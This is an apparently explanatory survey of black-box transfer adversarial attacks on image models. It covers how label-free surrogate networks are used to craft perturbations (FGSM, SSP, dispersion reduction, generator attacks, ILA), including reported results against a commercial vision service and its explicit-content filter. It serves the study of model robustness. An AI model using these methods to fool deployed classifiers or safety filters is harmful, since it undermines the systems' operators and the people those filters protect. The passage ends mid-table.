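# Black-box adversarial attacks from surrogate models trained without labels

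## Transfer attacks and what the attacker has to work with

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model under attack, called the victim, and so cannot directly work out which change will fool it. Attackers commonly get around this by computing the change on a model they control, called the surrogate, and sending the altered image to the victim. If the image also fools the victim, the attack has transferred.

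Surrogates have mostly been ordinary classifiers trained on large sets of labelled images. Since 2020, several groups have instead trained surrogates by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, so if attacks built on these surrogates transferred well, people with very few resources could carry out black-box attacks.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient-sign step

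The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change $r$ that would move an image $x$ to a chosen wrong label $l$ under a classifier $f$:

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. They found such a change for every sample they tried. AlexNet, an early deep classifier, labelled every photograph in a varied set "ostrich" after barely visible changes. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to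 zero.

Most later attacks instead fix a limit on the change and look for the most damaging image within it. The usual limit is $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x'$ is the altered image. No colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once. This $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person should not notice the change.

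Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied the standard recipe for spending the budget. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $J(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The attacker holds the weights fixed and works out how the loss changes with the pixels instead. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel value: positive if raising that value would raise the loss, negative if lowering it would. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) discards the size of each entry, keeps the sign, and moves every value by the full budget:

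$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that would work.

A linear model shows why such tiny changes can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Shifting each one by 1/255, a single step on the usual 8-bit scale, adds about as much as moving 590 inputs of average weight across their whole range. Random noise has no comparable effect because its shifts go in both directions and cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that deep networks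 behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Their main evidence is that such a crude attack works on so many models.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x'_k,y)\big)\big\}$$

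The clipping pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. They set the step $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0–255 scale, and for a budget of 16 their rule gives 20 steps. They called this the basic iterative method, but later papers mostly call it I-FGSM. They tested both methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with a classifier called Inception v3. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but larger budgets reduced it little further until 32. I-FGSM, which recomputes the gradient after every step, reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48.

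### From one model to another

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute gradients on the target model. Szegedy and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't need this access. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and trained a third network on the other half. Then they perturbed test digits until one of the first two networks misclassified all of them, and tested the other two networks on the perturbed digits.

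The network with different layer sizes but the same training data misclassified 26.2% of these digits. The network with no training data in common misclassified 5.9%, not much more than the 2.4% caused by random noise of similar size. When Szegedy and colleagues increased the perturbations' standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3% errors. These were small networks on an easy task, so the exact figures are a poor guide to modern models. The general pattern has held up better. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, though less well when the training data differ, and a larger perturbation can make up for much of that loss.

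A perturbation that reliably fools the surrogate may still transfer badly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a large set of attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16 out of 255 and the classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for FGSM. On VGG-16, a different convolutional network, the order flipped, with 36.5% for I-FGSM and 54.6% for FGSM. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, I-FGSM reached 7.5% and FGSM 11.9%. The usual explanation is that I-FGSM's repeated small steps overfit the perturbation to features of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Many newer attacks try to prevent this by smoothing the gradient or varying the input, and one of them, GRA, reached 84.6% on VGG-16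 and 46.3% on the transformer from the same surrogate. A gain in transfer can therefore come from the surrogate or from the attack procedure, so a comparison between surrogates has to use the same procedure for each.

All these figures are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer, are harder. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an experiment in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred from a surrogate ensemble of ImageNet models to Clarifai's commercial image-recognition service.

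### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack black-box when the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers, white-box when the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge lies in between. Papers on transfer attacks use "black-box" more loosely. *CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which trains its surrogate by contrasting images, observes that many "black-box" studies let the attacker train on the victim's own dataset, and it proposes separate names for the different cases. The table combines these distinctions with the older ones.

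| Setting | What the attacker has | Where labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim itself, weights included | In the loss of the gradient step, which takes the image's correct label |
| Query-based | The victim's answers to images the attacker submits | In the answers: the victim supplies class names or scores |
| Cross-architecture | The victim's training data, but not its architecture or weights | In training the surrogate classifier, then again in the gradient step |
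| No-box, or relaxed cross-domain | A few images of the kind the victim handles | On those few images, if the method calls for them |
| Strict cross-domain | No knowledge of the victim's data or of its classes | On some other image collection, if the surrogate is a classifier |

The cross-architecture setting is gray-box by NIST's definitions, since the attacker holds data with the same distribution as the victim's. Sources also disagree slightly about the no-box row. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) assume that the attacker has none of the victim's training images, only about twenty similar ones gathered independently. Li, Wu and colleagues classify the same study under a setting where the attacker has a small portion of the training data or labels, which would make the attack somewhat easier.

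An attacker can use labels to train the surrogate, to compute the perturbation, or both. Two of the three training methods in the no-box study use no labels, but its attack loss still compares each image with images from another class, so the attacker must know which images share a class. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels in either step.

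A surrogate trained without labels spares the attacker from labelling images, though the attacker must still find suitable images and pay for the training. It may also help in the strict cross-domain setting. A surrogate classifier learns its own classes, which may have nothing to do with the victim's, so an attack on its class scores may damage only the distinctions that those classes depend on. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a network with no classes to learn cannot overfit to any one classification task, so disturbing its features should do more general harm. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since training without labels could equally well produce features that no classifier relies on.

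Unlabelled data may be what a real attacker has most of. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim, how much information each query returns, how much the attacker's data overlap with the victim's, and how much data the attacker has. They considered access to pretrained models separately. They found no attacks for an attacker who has plentiful data from a different source but cannot query the victim, although they thought this case was likely to be common in practice. Malik and colleagues trained one of their surrogates on 79,000 unlabelled paintings for use against classifiers of photographs, which seems to fit this case.

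### Surrogates that learn from the victim

Some attacks described as using unlabelled data train on labels supplied by the victim model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an early example, in which the attacker generates synthetic images, submits them to the victim, and trains a substitute classifier on the answers, so the attacker needs no human labels. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with the victim on 78.01% of test digits in the plain version of the scheme and 89.28% in the better one.

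*SemiAdv* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of queries. The attacker starts with a pool of unlabelled images and queries the victim for labels on a random subset, submitting each image only once. The substitute model then predicts labels for the rest. The paper reports success rates above 90% after a few hundred queries on average. This is few compared with other query-based attacks, some of which need thousands of queries for a single image, but the attacker still needs access to the victim and leaves a record there. From here on, "label-free surrogate" means one trained on images alone, where the attacker does not contact the victim until submitting the finished adversarial image.

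### Three ways to learn without labels

Self-supervised learning replaces human labels with a training signal derived from the images themselves. Three families of these methods matter for surrogates, and one photograph of a dog on a lawn can illustrate all three.

In a *pretext task*, the training program changes a photograph in a known way and trains the network to undo or identify the change. It might rotate the picture by 90 degrees and train the network to restore the upright version or name the angle, or it might cut the picture into four tiles, shuffle them, and train the network to put them back in order. The hope is that a network can only do this well by learning something about how dogs and lawns normally look. With very few pictures, though, it can memorise the answers instead, which Malik and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to training a surrogate on twenty images.

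*Contrastive learning* starts from two altered copies of the photograph, perhaps one cropped to the dog's head and one mirrored and blurred. Training pushes the network to give both copies similar features, which are the list of numbers it computes to describe an image. Many versions also push the features of other photographs away from these, so that a dog and a teapot don't get the same description. Some later methods leave out this second part and still learn useful features.

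*Masked image modelling* divides the photograph into a grid of patches and hides many of them, say the dog's ear and half of the grass. The network must predict the hidden patches from the visible ones. This is also a pretext task in the broad sense, but the method has become important enough to have its own name.

A network trained in any of these ways outputs features, a reconstructed picture or a guess at the answer to a puzzle, rather than probabilities for classes such as "dog" or "ostrich". The loss $J$ in the gradient-sign step is computed from class probabilities, so an attacker with a label-free surrogate has to maximise some other quantity.

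### How papers score an attack

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of perturbed images that the victim still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the right class gets the highest score.

*Attack success rate* is the share of perturbed images that fool the victim. Wang and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the number of all perturbed images, so their success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. Other papers count only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a victim classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. After the attack, it still gets 240 of those 800 right, and the 200 it had misclassified stay wrong. Accuracy under attack is then 24%, and the success rate is 76% if all 1,000 images count but 70% if only the 800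 do. If all images count, an attack that changed nothing would still have a success rate of 20%.

A researcher needs labels to tell whether the victim model was fooled, even if the surrogate was trained without them and the attacker never had any.

Segmentation models mark which pixels belong to an object, so a simple right or wrong will not do. The *Jaccard index* divides the overlap of the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ by the area that they cover together:

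$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If both regions contain 100 pixels and share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. A perfect match scores 1, and papers often report the score multiplied by 100.

Object detectors draw boxes and name what is in them. *Mean average precision* (mAP) uses the same overlap ratio, applied to boxes. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box by at least some threshold. Moving down the detector's boxes in order of confidence gives a series of values for precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. The notation [0.5:0.95], which Malik and colleagues use, means the score is also averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95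 in steps of 0.05. This measure is demanding, and the detector they attacked scores only 39.7 out of 100 on clean images, so a fall of ten points means much more than it would in classification accuracy.

### Putting the budgets on one scale

Some papers give the budget on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and others on a scale of 0 to 255. Multiplying the 0–1 figure by 255 makes them comparable.

| Budget, 0–1 range | Budget, 0–255 range | Where it occurs |
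|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Li, Guo and Chen; Malik and colleagues |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | Li, Guo and Chen, as a stricter alternative |
| 0.063 | 16 | Wang and colleagues; the ceiling in most experiments by Kurakin and colleagues |
| 0.039 | 10 | Other papers on transfer attacks |

The conversion only works if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In one well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues equate a budget of 0.007 with a single step of an 8-bit image, because the network rescales its inputs. On a 0–1 range, a single step would be about 0.004.

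Kurakin and colleagues limited perturbations to 16 in most of their experiments because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The budget of 25.5 common in work on surrogates trained from a few images is 60% larger than that, and more than two and a half times the budget of 10. In the 2013 digit experiment, scaling up the perturbations by much less than a factor of two raised transfer between networks with no shared training data from 5.9% to 43%. Accuracy under attack at a budget of 25.5 therefore can't be compared with accuracy at 10 to determine which surrogate is better.

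## Attacking a network that predicts no class

A label-free surrogate offers no class loss to maximise, but it still turns every image into features, so the attacker can look for the small change to the image that alters those features most. If $h(x)$ stands for the features at a chosen layer and $d$ for a measure of distance, the task is

$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

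The attack uses the clean image's features as the reference point, so it needs no label. For $d$, an attacker can use the sum of squared differences, the average absolute difference, or a measure based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two feature vectors. If the surrogate outputs a picture, the attacker can increase the error in that picture instead, as Malik and colleagues did.

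### Why the attack cannot start at the clean image

Take the squared distance, $D(x')=\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2^2$. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla D(x') = 2\,J_h(x')^\top\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix that records how each feature responds to each pixel. At $x'=x$ the bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, and I-FGSM would return the clean image however many steps it took. The distance can't be negative and equals zero at the clean image, so the attack starts at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it is at its maximum there. The unsquared distance has a kink at that point and no well-defined slope.

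The attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise before the first step. The attacker can also pass a randomly resized or cropped copy of the image through the surrogate, so that its features already differ from the reference.

A toy surrogate with two pixels and two features makes this concrete. Let $h(x)=Wx$ with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and a budget of 0.1 per pixel. The perturbation $(0.1,\,0.1)$ moves the features by $(0.2,\,0.1)$, a squared distance of $0.04+0.01=0.05$. The perturbation $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ moves them by $(0,\,-0.1)$, a squared distance of only 0.01. Both use the full budget on both pixels, but the changes reinforce each other in the first case and cancel in the first feature in the second.

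For a perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ the gradient is $2(\delta_1+\delta_2,\;\delta_1+2\delta_2)$, which is zero at $(0,0)$. From a random start of $(0.01,\,0.01)$ it is $(0.04,\,0.06)$. Both components are positive, and repeated steps lead to $(0.1,\,0.1)$, one of the two best perturbations (the other is $(-0.1,\,-0.1)$). But a start of $(0.02,\,-0.015)$ gives a gradient of $(0.01,\,-0.02)$, and small steps from there end at $(0.1,\,-0.1)$, where the attack stalls at a fifth of the possible distance. If the starting noise is uniform on a small square around the clean image, one start in eight ends this way. A random start avoids the zero gradient but doesn't guarantee a good result, so running the attack from several starts can help.

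### Why damaged features can mislead another network

So far the attacker has disturbed only the surrogate, and hopes that the victim relies on similar features. A dog-breed classifier, an object detector and a segmentation model have different outputs, but they all use edges, textures and simple shapes, and their later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. A perturbation that corrupts these shared features should therefore harm all three.

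Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, put part of this argument into algebra. Suppose a later layer computes a score $y=w^\top a$ from features $a$, and a high score means that the layer has detected something useful. Their attack reduces the standard deviation of the features, in other words it makes the features more alike. A small step in that direction changes the score by an amount proportional to

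$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

The score falls whenever the weights tend to be large where the features are large. The paper argues that this is normally so when a network has recognised something. The formula does not require $y$ to be a class score.

The argument has three gaps. A high score can also come from weights and features that are large on average without varying together, in which case the covariance need not be positive. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so lowering all the scores equally doesn't change its prediction. The algebra also covers only layers applied to the surrogate's own features, so transfer to a victim with different features is an assumption that experiments have to test.

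A large feature distance also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, even if the surrogate and victim use identical features. Suppose a victim uses the toy surrogate's features and decides by the first feature minus twice the second. The "stronger" perturbation $(0.1,\,0.1)$ changes this quantity by $0.2-0.2=0$, while the "weaker" $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ changes it by 0.2. An attacker who maximises distance assumes that a large change in the features will usually affect the victim's decision.

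The choice of layer affects how likely the attack is to transfer. Lu and colleagues tried different layers of VGG-16 and found that attacking the middle ones did the most damage to detectors and segmentation models. They reason that the pixel budget limits how much features near the input can change, and that features near the output already vary so little that the attack can't reduce their variation much further. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, also got the best transfer from a middle layer of a VGG network and suggest that deeper layers are too specific to the surrogate's labels. A surrogate trained without labels can't specialise in them, but its last layers may specialise in the pretext task.

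### Self-supervised perturbation

In a small experiment, Naseer and colleagues attacked Inception v3 and tested the images on a related network, Inception v4. As I-FGSM took more steps, it fooled the second network less often and distorted the features less. A variant with momentum, which transfers better, maintained its distortion. This is only a correlation across two attacks, but it led them to maximise feature distance directly.

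Their method, self-supervised perturbation (SSP), first adds random noise to the image. It then repeatedly measures how far the image's features are from those of the clean image, moves every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases this distance, and clips the result to the budget. They developed SSP to produce training images for a defensive network that cleans perturbed images, but also tested it as an attack.

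With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 out of 255, SSP reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 5.3%. I-FGSM reduced it to 69.2%, and DIM, a stronger attack on the class loss, to 14.7%. The gap between SSP and DIM is wider in top-5 accuracy, where an image counts as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. SSP reduced this to 11.0% and DIM to 38.8%. Naseer and colleagues conclude that attacks on the class loss push an image just over the border into a neighbouring class, while SSP moves it far from its original category. The same objective also worked against the object detector RetinaNet, reducing its mean average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 from 53.78 to 5.16.

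### Dispersion reduction

Lu and colleagues took their idea from contrast. Objects in a photograph become hard to make out when its contrast is low, so lowering the "contrast" of a feature map, the grid of values that a layer outputs, might make its contents unreadable for later layers. Their attack, dispersion reduction (DR), minimises the standard deviation $g$ of the feature map at layer $k$:

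$$\min_{x'}\; g\big(h_k(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

An earlier version, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), describes the attack's ideal result as a feature map whose elements all have the same value. The limit on pixel changes normally keeps the attack well short of this.

Dispersion reduction (DR) lowers the standard deviation of the perturbed image's features without comparing them with the clean image's. The features of a normal photograph vary, so the standard deviation has a nonzero gradient at the clean image and the attack can start there without added noise. DR always pushes the features towards uniformity, whereas self-supervised perturbation (SSP) moves them far from their original values in any direction.

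DR harmed several unrelated functions of Google's commercial image-recognition service when Lu and colleagues attacked it without knowing its design. They used 100 images per task and a perturbation budget of 16, and counted the service's answers on the clean images as correct. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the service kept its main label for 23% of images under DR and 39% under DIM. Its explicit-content filter still flagged 35% of explicit images under DR and 57% under DIM. Under DR, the service read only 4.1% of words correctly.

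However, part of DR's advantage over other attacks may come from its settings. In the tests on Google's service, DIM ran with its usual 20 steps. In separate tests on object detectors, Lu and colleagues also ran the other attacks with DR's settings, which use more and larger steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this change lowered RetinaNet's score under the momentum attack from 12.0 to 5.8 on one dataset, close to the 5.3 under DR. DR remained ahead in most of their comparisons, but often by a small margin.

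### Label-free objective, labelled surrogate

The SSP and DR experiments both used surrogates trained with labels. For SSP, Naseer and colleagues took features from a VGG network trained to classify ImageNet. For DR, Lu and colleagues used VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152 classifiers. The attacks ignore the class scores, but labels shaped the features they disturb. The results therefore support attacking features but don't show whether a surrogate trained without labels would work. An attacker can choose separately whether to target features or class scores and whether to train the surrogate with labels, and attacks exist for all four combinations.

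| | Surrogate trained with labels | Surrogate trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attack objective uses labels | I-FGSM on an ImageNet classifier | The rotation and jigsaw surrogates of Li, Guo and Chen |
| Attack objective uses no labels | SSP and DR | CDTA; the surrogates of Malik and colleagues |

CDTA, the contrastive attack of Li and colleagues, pushes features away from their clean values at several layers at once.

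### One image at a time, or a trained generator

SSP and DR solve a new optimisation problem for each image. An attacker can instead train a generator, a second network that outputs a perturbed version of any image in a single pass. The surrogate stays fixed during training and supplies the gradients that improve the generator.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced a generator attack known as CDA. The generator produces an altered image, the attacker clips it to the budget, and a fixed classifier $f$ scores both the clean and the altered version. Training then maximises

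$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x')-f(x),\,y\big)$$

This loss is large when the altered image scores much lower than the clean one on class $y$, whereas ordinary cross-entropy depends only on $f(x')$. With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, replacing cross-entropy with this loss increased the share of ImageNet photographs on which DenseNet-121 changed its prediction, from 66.45% to 75.21%. The attacker can use the classifier's own prediction on the clean image as $y$, so the training images need no human labels. However, CDA does not work on a surrogate that outputs no class scores.

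The paper reports success rates of about 99% for generators trained on paintings or cartoons, but these were trained against ImageNet classifiers. At a budget of 10, one trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 98.97% of photographs but ResNet-152 on only 47.90%. A much stricter test used a surrogate that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The attack still transferred from this unrelated task, but far less effectively. The generator trained on paintings against this surrogate changed ResNet-50's prediction on 31.52% of photographs, compared with 18.06% for random noise.

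In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the class loss with one that trains a generator, BIA, to lower the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features at a middle layer. This loss has zero gradient when the clean and perturbed images are identical, but training doesn't start there because an untrained generator already changes its input. The loss would work with any surrogate that has features, but they again used ImageNet classifiers.

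They also tested two additions meant for unfamiliar kinds of images. One rescales the training images with random brightness and contrast statistics, to imitate other image collections. The other averages the feature map across its channels to locate the main object, and gives the object's positions more weight in the loss.

Zhang and colleagues compared basic BIA with the earlier methods at a budget of 10. They attacked four coarse classifiers, which recognise categories such as digits or everyday objects, and nine fine-grained ones, which distinguish bird species, car models or aircraft types. The table gives average accuracy under attack with VGG-16 as the surrogate. PGD here is essentially I-FGSM from a random start.

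| Attack | Method | What it attacks | Coarse victims (%) | Fine-grained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| PGD | Per image | Class loss | 74.2 | 84.3 |
| DIM | Per image | Class loss | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| DR | Per image | Features | 69.3 | 86.3 |
| SSP | Per image | Features | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| CDA | Generator | Class loss | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| BIA | Generator | Features | 59.9 | 51.1 |

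BIA does best in both columns, and weighting by object position lowers the fine-grained figure further, to 40.7%. But attacking features is not reliably better than attacking a class loss. On the fine-grained victims, DR was weaker than plain PGD. Generators aren't always stronger either. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, CDA left the coarse victims at 74.3%, while SSP left them at 68.2%. BIA's lead over CDA also didn't hold in later tests by Li and colleagues, where CDA had a higher average success rate than both extended versions of BIA on all four image collections (comics, flowers, birds and food). Whether a generator should attack features or class scores seems to depend on the victims and the set-up.

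A per-image attack needs no training data beyond the surrogate's, but at 100 steps it runs each image forwards and backwards through the surrogate 100 times. BIA trains its generator once on about 1.2 million images, which takes roughly as many passes as attacking 12,000 images individually. After that, the generator perturbs each new image in a single pass. A generator therefore suits an attacker with a large image collection to train on and many images to perturb. Someone with twenty images has little to train it on, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small training sets may limit how well a generator works on new images.

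### Aids to transfer

An attacker can combine most of these attacks with general techniques for improving transfer. Researchers developed several of these techniques for class losses, but they work on the gradient or the input image, so they can also be used with a feature objective.

**Momentum** carries over part of the direction from earlier steps:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla L(x'_t)}{\|\nabla L(x'_t)\|_1},\qquad x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

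Here $L$ is whatever the attack maximises, and $\mu$, often set to 1, controls how much of the past direction is kept. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops a steep gradient at one step from dominating those at other steps. Momentum builds up in pixels that the gradient keeps pushing the same way, and mostly cancels in pixels that it pushes up at one step and down at the next. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its success rate by 21.4 points on VGG-16, to 57.9%, and by 7 points on the vision transformer, to 14.5%. With squared feature distance and no random start, the first gradient is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

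**Input diversity** randomly resizes and pads the image before the surrogate computes the gradient, usually with a fixed probability at each step. This favours perturbations that still work after small changes in size and position. DIM combines input diversity with momentum. When Naseer and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the momentum attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 38.9%, and DIM reduced it to 15.9%. CDTA transforms the image at every step, which also lets it start from the clean image without added noise.

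**Smoothing** blurs the gradient or the perturbation. The usual version approximates an average of the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the image, because different networks may rely on slightly different regions. Smoothing can raise or lower the success rate. With CDA's generator trained on paintings against Inception v3, it lowered the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6% but raised the rate on an adversarially trained victim from 69.3% to 85.2%. In Li and colleagues' cross-domain tests, smoothing raised DIM's average success rate on comics from 38.5% to 70.3% and lowered it on flowers from 17.5% to 15.6%.

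**The intermediate-level attack** (ILA) improves on an adversarial example that another attack has already produced. Suppose that attack turned $x$ into $x'$. ILA records the direction in which it moved the surrogate's features at a middle layer, $v=h(x')-h(x)$, and then looks for a new image $x''$ within the same budget that moves them as far as possible in that direction:

$$\max_{x''}\; v^\top\big(h(x'')-h(x)\big)$$

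ILA needs no labels itself, though the attack that supplies $v$ may. Its gradient at the clean image is $J_h(x)^\top v$, which is generally not zero. ILA can strengthen a good direction, but it depends on the first attack to find one. In the toy example, a weak first attack that stopped at $(0.02,\,0.01)$ would move the features by $v=(0.03,\,0.01)$. ILA's gradient would then be $(0.03,\,0.04)$, and following its signs leads to $(0.1,\,0.1)$, the best answer available. If the first attack ended at $(0.1,\,-0.1)$ instead, $v$ would be $(0,\,-0.1)$ and the gradient for the first pixel would be zero, so ILA would change only the second pixel.

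## Surrogates trained on twenty images by undoing rotations and jigsaws

An attack on features only works if the surrogate has learned useful ones, which is hard with only a handful of training images. The term "no-box" was in use before 2020, but when Li and colleagues took up the problem that year, they knew of no practical attack in this setting. A conference reviewer of their paper also called their attack the first. Their attacker has at most twenty images from two classes, such as ten dogs and ten teapots, including the images the attacker wants to alter.

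### Why a classifier and a plain autoencoder both fall short

An ordinary classifier can fit the twenty training images without learning much about what they show. With two classes, each label provides at most one bit of information, so a network with millions of weights can fit all twenty labels in countless ways. If the dogs happen to stand on grass, the network may only need to detect green pixels near the bottom of the picture. Otherwise, it can memorise an accidental detail of each picture. Either way, the training loss falls to almost nothing, which leaves almost no training signal for learning more about dogs.

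Li and colleagues saw this with several kinds of network. Training converged quickly, but on new images from the same two classes, VGG classifiers were right only 68.49% of the time and ResNets 63.65%, where guessing would give about 50%. Standard remedies, such as randomly altering the training images or switching off parts of the network during training, helped only a little.

An autoencoder gets many more training targets from the same pictures. Its encoder turns an image into features, its decoder turns the features back into an image, and training reduces the squared difference between the output and the original. Every pixel value is a target, so twenty colour images of 224 by 224 pixels supply about three million. The same filters also have to work on every patch of every picture, which makes memorising harder. But the network can reconstruct images without learning anything about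 objects. To reproduce a patch of fur, it needs the patch's colours and edges, and the same features would work equally well for a carpet. Attacks on such a surrogate may therefore miss the features the victim uses to tell a dog from a teapot.

### Restoring a rotated or shuffled image

The remedy was to keep the autoencoder but give it a pretext task. A transformation $T$ either rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees or cuts it into four shuffled tiles, and the network has to output the original:

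$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(T(x_i)))-x_i\big\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, and Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder. If $T$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the loss of the plain autoencoder.

The network can no longer succeed by copying patches. It needs cues such as the position of a dog's legs or head, which are more informative about objects than a patch's colours. It could still memorise the answers, since twenty images at four angles give only 80 different inputs. The evidence that the harder task helps is indirect, since it comes from how well the resulting attacks transfer.

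### An attack loss that brings labels back

The trained surrogate outputs a picture, so Li and colleagues built a substitute for the class loss out of distances between pictures. Write $g(x')$ for the surrogate's output on the altered image. For the rotation and jigsaw surrogates, the attack maximises

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log\frac{\exp(-\lambda\|g(x')-x\|^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lambda\|g(x')-\tilde{x}_j\|^2)}$$

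The sum in the denominator covers the clean image $x$ and one or more "negative" images, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, set to 1. With a single negative, the loss simplifies to $\log(1+e^{a-b})$, where $a$ is the squared distance from the output to the clean image and $b$ is the squared distance to the negative. If $a=1$ and $b=4$, the loss is about 0.05. If the attack changes these to 3 and 3.5, it rises to about 0.47. Raising the loss therefore pushes the surrogate's output away from the clean image and toward the negative. Unlike a plain feature distance, this loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so I-FGSM can start there without added noise.

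The complete attack is not label-free, because Li and colleagues draw the negatives from the other class. This hardly limits the attacker, who can sort twenty pictures into two classes in a minute. An attacker who picked negatives at random from a set of ten dogs and ten teapots would get the other class only 10 times in 19. The 2020 experiments don't include such a run, so how much the labels help is unknown.

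The full attack runs I-FGSM on this loss for 200 steps and then ILA on the encoder's features for another 100. A side experiment skipped the first stage and used ILA to move the features directly towards those of a picture from the other class. On surrogates trained with labels, this left the victims at 32.47% accuracy, compared with 31.26% for the full attack, so a picture from the other class evidently guides ILA well by itself. A picture from the same class might have worked as well, but that comparison is also missing.

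### Results on eight ImageNet classifiers

For the main test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, ten from each of 500 classes. The eight victims were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from the small MobileNet v2 to the much larger PNASNet. For comparison, they also used a surrogate ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the victims. The table gives the victims' average accuracy under attack at two budgets.

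| Surrogate | Training images | Labels in training | Budget 25.5 (%) | Budget 20.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
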